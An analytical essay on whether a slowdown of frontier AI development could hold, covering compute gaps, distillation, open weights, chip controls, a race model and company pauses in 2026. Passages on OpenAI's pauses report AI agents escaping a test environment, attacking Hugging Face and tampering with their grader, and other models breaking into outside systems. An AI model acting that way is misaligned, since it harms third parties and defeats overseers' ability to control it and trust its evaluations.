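Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the largest training runs at probably above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and growing about fivefold a year, so this is a plausible size for a model at or slightly beyond the frontier. A small group with 16 H100s can manage 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year, which leaves it short by a factor of 5,000. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, the gap closes after

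*t* = ln(5,000) / ln(*g*) years.

If the group also keeps replacing its chips, and the computing power it can afford grows 1.3-fold a year, then *g* becomes 1.3*g*.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years with the same 16 chips | Years with chips improving 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60-fold | 2 | 2 |
| 10-fold | 4 | 3 |
| 3-fold | 8 | 6 |
| 1.6-fold | 18 | 12 |
| 1.3-fold | 32 | 16 |

These figures assume steady progress, and that the group learns of every improvement immediately and has chips with enough memory for the job. They also assume that it gets the training right on the first attempt, works alone rather than pooling chips across many sites, and doesn't start from a model someone else trained. They exclude the year it spends on the training itself.

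The starting numbers matter less than the rate. If the ability really takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, the wait grows by two years at a threefold rate and by one year at a tenfold rate. Having 160 chips instead of 16 would shorten a group's wait by the same amount.

Both extremes are doubtful. The 1.3-fold rate comes from models trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, and this group has 20 million times as much. It has about 15 times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues used to represent large training runs in 2023, so it could already use most of the gains that they found only at large scale. But it would miss future methods that help only in still larger models.

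The 60-fold rate, however, comes from a period when large companies were spending heavily on research and regularly releasing models that others could learn from. If those companies had to stop, many of the improvements that small groups rely on would stop too. Rates between Gundlach and colleagues' 2.1-fold and Anson Ho's tenfold are easier to defend, and imply a wait of roughly four to twelve years.

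Slowing large developers could keep a new AI capability from small groups for years, though probably not permanently. It could also lengthen the delay by slowing the research that small groups depend on. If large developers carried on, small groups would match today's most advanced AI only after the leaders had moved far beyond it.

### AI agents as research staff

All these rates come from a period when people did most of the research. AI agents can write code and run experiments with little supervision, so they might give an individual the labour of a team. The best-known measure of their progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It tracks the length of the software and research tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports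 that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

Tadepalli's model of AI research gives a sense of what this could mean for one person. Let *L* be the number of human researchers, *X* the labour of the agents measured in human researchers, and α the share of research tasks that agents can do. The parameter σ describes how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another, and Tadepalli's main estimate for it is 0.61. Research output is then

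*R* = [α<sup>1/σ</sup> *X*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1−α)<sup>1/σ</sup> *L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

as long as α is no greater than *X*/(*L*+*X*). Above that point, output is simply *L* + *X*.

If one researcher has agents that do the work of 20 people, but the agents can handle only half of the tasks, output rises about fivefold, because the researcher has to do the other half alone. If the agents can handle 90% of the tasks, output rises about 20-fold. Output cannot rise more than 21-fold without more agents or more efficient ones, both of which require computing power or money.

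On these numbers, an individual could have the labour of a small laboratory but not its chips. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute needed to train models and run experiments, which is what small groups are short of. The reported speed-ups from agents come mainly from AI companies with vast compute, so they are poor evidence of what someone with 16 chips could do.

Anson Ho suggests that a shortage of hardware would matter because ideas that look good in small models can fail in large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many such failures. Agents could help an individual produce hundreds of promising ideas, but would not show which of them would work at scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, however many agents had worked on it.

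Better data may be more promising. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. For small models, those trials take little compute. In principle, 16 H100s could complete all 49 training runs in Patel and Han's main comparison in a working day.

Barnett fears something more drastic, a model good enough at AI research to drive rapid algorithmic progress on existing chips, without a new large training run. If most gains depend on scale, a small group with such a model would still struggle to use what it discovered. Anson Ho is inclined to think that many large gains that work at any scale would be hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already, but doesn't rule out that automated researchers could find them. Even if agents only doubled the pace of progress,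 so that the compute requirement fell ninefold a year instead of threefold, the eight-year wait would shrink to four.

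## How abilities pass from the leading companies to everyone else

A developer far behind the frontier can catch up without inventing much, as long as the leaders' ideas, models or chips keep reaching it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a company with little compute can make up for the shortage: finding better methods than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Only better methods of its own could put the company in front. Copying brings it closer, but there is less to copy if the leaders slow down.

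### Papers and people

Other developers learn from a published paper that something can be done and roughly how. Often, knowing that it works is enough for them to start work on their own version. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that training one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, compared with a speculative guess of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1.

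Copying from papers still takes time. Even a company that understood a new method the day it appeared might need three months to train a model with it. The leaders would advance in the meantime, and they read their followers' papers too. Epoch AI also points out that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so other people's results evidently haven't removed their need to experiment.

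When staff change employers, they can take knowledge that published papers leave out, though how much is hard to measure. Staff move both to and from the leading companies, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, or from universities to the big laboratories. Pay gives the leaders an advantage, because early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, but more and more of China's top graduates now work in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

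Companies can narrow both channels by publishing less, and they already keep many of their methods secret. Governments could go further by restricting research that raises general AI abilities and regularly interviewing researchers about their work, as Barnett suggests. This may be feasible because few people can advance the frontier, but it would fail if those people moved to a country that refused to take part.

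### Open weights

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model with all its abilities. The developer can then no longer monitor or ban users, repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains. Anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. A slowdown imposed after the release can't recall that model, though it can stop the next one.

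Running such a model can also be cheap. In a comparison by AISI, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 at the developers' advertised prices with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got less far.

How much ability spreads through open models depends on a handful of companies, whose policies keep changing. Meta championed open weights in 2024 and has since backed away. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards keeping its models closed. If the few companies with near-frontier open models stopped publishing them, this channel would shrink within months, though the models already published would remain available.

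### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure a lag is to find the earliest leading model that scored at least as well as a follower's new model on the same tests, then count the time between the two release dates. scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Someone planning a slowdown would want to know the forward-looking gap, which is the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. That requires a forecast, so published figures usually give the backward-looking gap.

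Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from school exams, with models as the pupils and tasks as the questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>), and CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro drew on 35 models and 16 sets of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same approach. Two other sources cover the newest models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is a running list of findings, and CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* relays a joint British and American assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

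| Follower | Ability tested | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyberattack | about 6 | CFR |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
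| Chinese models, average to late 2025 | General | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |

All the open-weight models named here are Chinese, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is now largely the same as China's lag behind America.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models two months older. CAISI found a gap of eight months, using a list of tests that it had fixed in advance and that included some nobody outside could practise on. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44% and 60%. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 sets of tests, also found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and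 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private figures deserve more trust because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen.

Measuring the lag by release dates also distorts it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, and it would add two months to the American lead to account for this. Companies also release models at intervals, so a single release can shrink or grow the lag by months in a day.

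A lag in months doesn't measure how much better the leader is. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had fallen to about 3%, but where both countries' models score above 90%, a 3% difference may represent many months of work. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. They say this was never true of DeepSeek's R1.

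The lag behind the leading companies shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average for open models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's figure for cyberattacks fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 in mid-2026. In 2026 the lag was roughly four to ten months, depending on the test.

Models that run on consumer hardware are a little further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. That lag is a better guide to narrow skills than to everything a frontier model can do, because the small models are narrower than their scores suggest. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's output scored 84% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97%, but only 34% on graduate-level science questions where R1 scored 72%.

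### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3. Distillation becomes a problem when a developer uses a competitor's model without permission. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described this as a breach of the companies' terms of service, and so a matter of contract.

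Training on a stronger model's worked answers appeals to followers because it lets them skip much of the trial and error, called reinforcement learning, that frontier models now learn from. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers spend more than half of their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 15% to 46% by training it on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

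Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company get close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute, and with far less in a narrow field such as mathematics. But a much smaller model can't retain all the knowledge of the model it is distilled from, and a developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning to produce a good reasoning model.

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Later accusations were much larger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic has since attributed these exchanges to four of the seven Chinese companies it names:

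| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | June and July |

OpenAI made a similar complaint on 30 September about activity by more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Three American security agencies had issued a joint warning earlier that month.

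Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China's government called the American claims "unfounded accusations" and described distillation as common practice. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Alibaba had not replied to questions when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Their article quotes a former research head at SenseTime, a Chinese company also on Anthropic's list, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also stresses that the technique is widely accepted. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*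 (2026) relays a report that an American company, Thinking Machines, used the technique on a Chinese model, generating some early training data with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, which come from its own records. The company also competes with the firms it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls. The counts are probably good evidence that someone was collecting Claude's answers on a huge scale, but they are little help in judging how much anyone's model improved as a result.

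American companies have strengthened their defences against copying. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its new measures cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic expects people to find ways round its measures. Hiding a model's reasoning also gives less protection in programming, because the finished code is itself good training material. IBTimes UK relays an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when Claude became harder to copy. A company could prevent almost all copying by keeping its best models to itself or offering them only to chosen customers, but it would then earn much less from them.

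### Stolen weights and exported chips

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would get everything that open weights provide. Theft would be much faster than distillation and would lose none of the model's ability. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so better security is the only real defence. Barnett observes that even an honest government would struggle to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a model. But the thief gets only one model and whatever research help it provides, and still needs chips to run it widely or to train a better one.

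Chips let a follower develop its own abilities or use the ones it copies. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but some Chinese companies still get access to them. According to CFR, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which American rules may soon prevent.

The restrictions still have some effect. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, so the same budget buys a bit over a third less. AI Futures Project also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. By these figures, lower spending explains more of China's shortage than higher prices do, though companies may be spending less partly because they can't get the chips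 they want.

China won't soon make enough AI chips to replace those it can't import. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which the chips produced by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, have 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic argues that closing the leaks in export controls and also stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the combined pressure could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

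### Training over the internet

Developers normally train a large model in one data centre, or in a few linked by very fast connections. Distributed training splits the work among distant groups of chips that exchange updates less often. It could let many small owners pool their hardware, and so weaken any rule that relies on monitoring only large data centres.

So far, training runs spread across distant sites have used far less computation than those of the leading companies. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers across three continents. The model processed a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in training. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI guesses that o1, released the same year, took nearly 700 times as much. Both distributed runs and those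 of the leading companies have grown since.

Spreading a training run across many sites doesn't reduce the computation it needs. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would still take about 80,000 H100s for a year, and more if slow connections left them idle. Someone would have to find that many chips outside the data centres of companies that had agreed to stop. If the methods improve enough to make this practical, Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the size at which monitoring starts, though this would mean more intrusive inspection.

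### How much of the followers' progress is borrowed

Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If that is right, followers slow down when leaders do. But Chinese developers will carry on regardless if they would have got nearly as far without American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore distinguish between ability that comes from China's own chips, talent and data and ability that derives from the United States, to find out what the gap would be if the Americans slowed down.

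The most explicit estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, as reported by ChinaTalk. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how ability has grown with compute in the past, that alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The measured lead is only about half that, and the institute estimates that distillation accounts for the other 6.5 months or so. ChinaTalk suspects that borrowing as a whole accounts for slightly more, because followers also buy older training data cheaply and adopt methods that leaders have already tested. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, likewise told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

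The arithmetic is easy to check. If a lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio *r*, and a ratio of 16 gives 13 months, then

lead = 13 × ln(*r*) / ln(16) months.

Recovering half of the lead is then equivalent to having four times the compute. This agrees with Epoch AI's separate guess that distillation gives a several-fold gain.

But the answer depends heavily on the ratio. The AI Futures Project discusses an American advantage of about five to one, counting whole countries and not just the top companies. With *r* = 5, the formula gives a lead of 7.5 months, which is about the measured lead, so borrowing would explain almost nothing. The 16-to-one figure is the better comparison for frontier models because it counts the companies that train them. Still, the estimate is not firm, because changing this one uncertain input can reduce it from half to nearly zero.

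Other evidence is suggestive. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but similar output can't prove that one company trained on another's answers. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the newest frontier models at cyberattack, although Moonshot claims it rivals them overall. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites this unevenness as support for the distillation charge, but a model could show the same pattern if its developer had concentrated its own training on other skills.

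Chinese developers also invent things. DeepSeek devised efficient methods that others adopted, and more than half of the authors at a leading AI conference are of Chinese origin, according to the Hindustan Times' account of top researchers. The new defences against distillation will better test how much borrowing matters. If it matters as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, and the defences hold, China's lag should widen noticeably during 2027. For now, borrowing seems likely to account for several months of China's position, but unlikely to account for most of its ability.

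If copying the leaders saves a follower even a few months, that makes a large difference to how long the leaders can slow down before it overtakes them. Suppose the leaders slow to a fraction *s* of their former speed, and a follower working without copying would stay *g* months behind the leaders' old path. The follower overtakes them after *g*/(1 − *s*) months. If the leaders halve their speed, a follower that is 7 months behind without copying overtakes them in 14 months. A follower that is 7 months behind only because it copies, and would be 13 months behind alone, takes 26 months.

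The second figure is a best case, because models the follower has already copied can speed up its own research, and a government that sees a chance to take the lead may spend more on chips. A developer that only copies would never overtake the leaders, but it could catch up if they stopped training and kept selling their best models. It would then have time to learn everything it could from those models.

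## What rivals do when one company holds back

When one company slows down, its competitors can match it, ignore it or speed up to take advantage. The leading American companies are so closely matched that one of them can lose its place by halting even briefly.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

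A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Teams don't care who wins safely when *e* is 0, but when it is 1, they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a strong team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.9, while a weaker team has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.5. Their scores (capability minus safety) are −0.1 and 0.1, so the weaker team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The strong team could have won by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, but the weaker team would then have reason to cut its own safety further, and so on.

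This stops at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The calculation is simplest if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams take full precautions if that figure is 1 or more. Safety therefore falls when there are more teams or they are more hostile, and rises with μ, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

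Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but if each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of one falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

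In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing that a rival is close pushes a team to take more risks, while knowing that it is far ahead lets it be careful. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When skill matters little and enmity is low, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. AI companies publish test scores and try each other's products, so they know fairly well how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can also damage the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. This is a practical problem for any pause, since a company can't confirm that a rival has stopped without learning something about its work.

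The model leaves a lot out. Its teams choose once, whereas real companies watch each other for years and can respond. Caution only slows a team down in the model, but it may also help a real company keep customers who would leave if its models broke into other people's computers. Every team in the model is also certain to build the AI, so none can choose to stop.

### When the prize may destroy the winner

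In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace objects to treating AI as an ordinary arms race. In such a race, a country gains an advantage by arming when its neighbour doesn't, so it is better off arming whatever the neighbour does. But if the first advanced AI might kill everyone, including its builders, being first may not be worth it, and stopping can be in each side's own interest.

Adding the option of stopping to the model shows when this holds. Suppose two equally matched companies each value a world without the new AI at 0.7, and *e* is 0.5. One company's expected payoffs are then:

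| Chance that an AI causes disaster | Both stop | Only this company builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

At a 10% risk, a company does better by building, whatever its rival does, even though both would be slightly better off if both stopped. At a 50% risk, it does best by doing the same as its rival, so good evidence that the rival has stopped is enough to make it stop too, without threats or bribes.

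A company can do better by stopping even if its rival continues. Suppose the companies care less about losing (*e* = 0.2), and the pressure of a race raises the risk from 35% to 50%. If its rival stops, a company gets a payoff of 0.70 by stopping, compared with 0.65 by building. If its rival builds, it gets 0.52 by stopping, compared with 0.45 by building.

Grace is right that the usual picture assumes too much, but her objection applies only to companies that believe the danger is large. If one company puts the risk at 50% and another puts it at 10%, the second will build regardless of what the first does, and the first will then want to build too. Her objection therefore makes a slowdown more plausible mainly among developers who share the same fears.

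### Early restraint and conditional promises

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. The company explained the following year in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Microsoft and Google rushed to release chatbots, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Holding Claude back may have delayed the chatbot boom by a few months, but it also let OpenAI become the best-known company in the field.

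Anthropic held a model back again in early 2025. Days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety staff feared the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei told them to take as long as they needed to check, and the model turned out to be less risky than they had feared.

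In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic thought stopping alone would only change who was in the lead, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Felstead thinks the 2023 pause letter failed for much the same reason, since no company could be confident that the others would follow.

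A conditional promise makes sense when each company would stop if the others did. But a company gives up nothing by making one until somebody builds a way to check compliance, so the promise alone is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do.

### OpenAI's pauses and the employees' letter

OpenAI's first halts of 2026 followed failures of its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) disclosed that OpenAI had paused internal access to a model trained for very long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. Staff restored limited access once they had better tests and monitoring.

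A day later OpenAI announced a far worse incident. About 1,200 of its AI agents had escaped from a closed environment during a test of hacking skills, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them.

Within days, 1,224 employees of frontier developers had signed the July letter asking Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thinks so many signed because the letter did not yet call for a slowdown, so they could support preparing for one without agreeing that it was time.

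Amodei signed the letter, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An early count relayed by thezvi, which took employee numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording was far too mild for a technology that many experts think could wipe out humanity.

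The letter is good evidence that senior people at competing companies feared the race and wanted a way out of it. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because about 96% of the staff counted had not signed.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. The company had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after early signs that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. Engineers used the time to isolate training systems from the internet and extend monitoring. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), Altman said the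 industry should agree on shared safety standards, but OpenAI had acted alone.

None of OpenAI's rivals seems to have stopped because OpenAI did. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, reserving its strongest hacking abilities for selected testers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals.

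The pause may still have made the model safer. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their assigned task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found that Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work. But the company had also changed Astra's training data and grading, so these results can't show how much the pause contributed.

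OpenAI halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, on how hard it is to get a model to stay within its task without giving up carelessly at every obstacle.

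### Amodei's September essay

Other companies besides OpenAI were also losing control of their models. Over the summer, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that theirs had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that one or two more years before AI reached what he called critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety work (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

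The essay proposes three steps, which Holland & Knight describe in detail. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. These independent experts would have much the same access as employees and could check safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whether or not other companies did.

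Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits. A model that could break into software by itself, for example, might have to pass safety tests before its developer could train it further. Companies could also limit how much compute they use for training or how much they use AI to improve AI. The last step is a worldwide agreement that includes authoritarian governments, with inspections to enforce it.

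Three of Dario Amodei's main competitors agreed with him within days, but they agreed to different things. According to The Indian Express article *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the same subject for weeks and would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors test each other's models before release. Hassabis called the direction correct and linked it to his own proposal for an industry body that would set standards and test models. Only Altman made a new commitment, which was to admit evaluators rather than to train more slowly.

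The investor David Sacks asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's help, since nothing stopped them from slowing down on their own. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Expansión lists Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those who rejected the call.

Sacks had a point about what each company could do alone, but he did not address the reason companies give for not doing it. A company that stops alone takes on all the disadvantages, while everyone shares any benefit. His argument is stronger for measures that put a company at little disadvantage if it acts alone, such as admitting evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to do without waiting for a law.

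### The November delay and the replies

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, announced a measure that did involve a sacrifice. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along. No incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems.

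Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the filters meant to catch misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it improved its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. This wait is much shorter than the nine months others have suggested, but it may show what a developer gives up by following such a rule.

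Delaying pretraining puts off the next model, while pausing releases keeps existing abilities from customers and distillers but still lets the developer use them. Smaller experiments continued throughout, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up part of the lost time. The AI Futures Project expects the training delay to put off dangerous abilities by only a few days.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WSOC-TV reports, less than two weeks after the company first sold shares to the public. One day's trading is not enough to show why, but the rise is some evidence against the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for waiting.

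OpenAI replied within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested measure, from Pachocki, was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *N* words that actually come next in a text probabilities of *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, its perplexity is

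(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

A model that always gives the right word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one.

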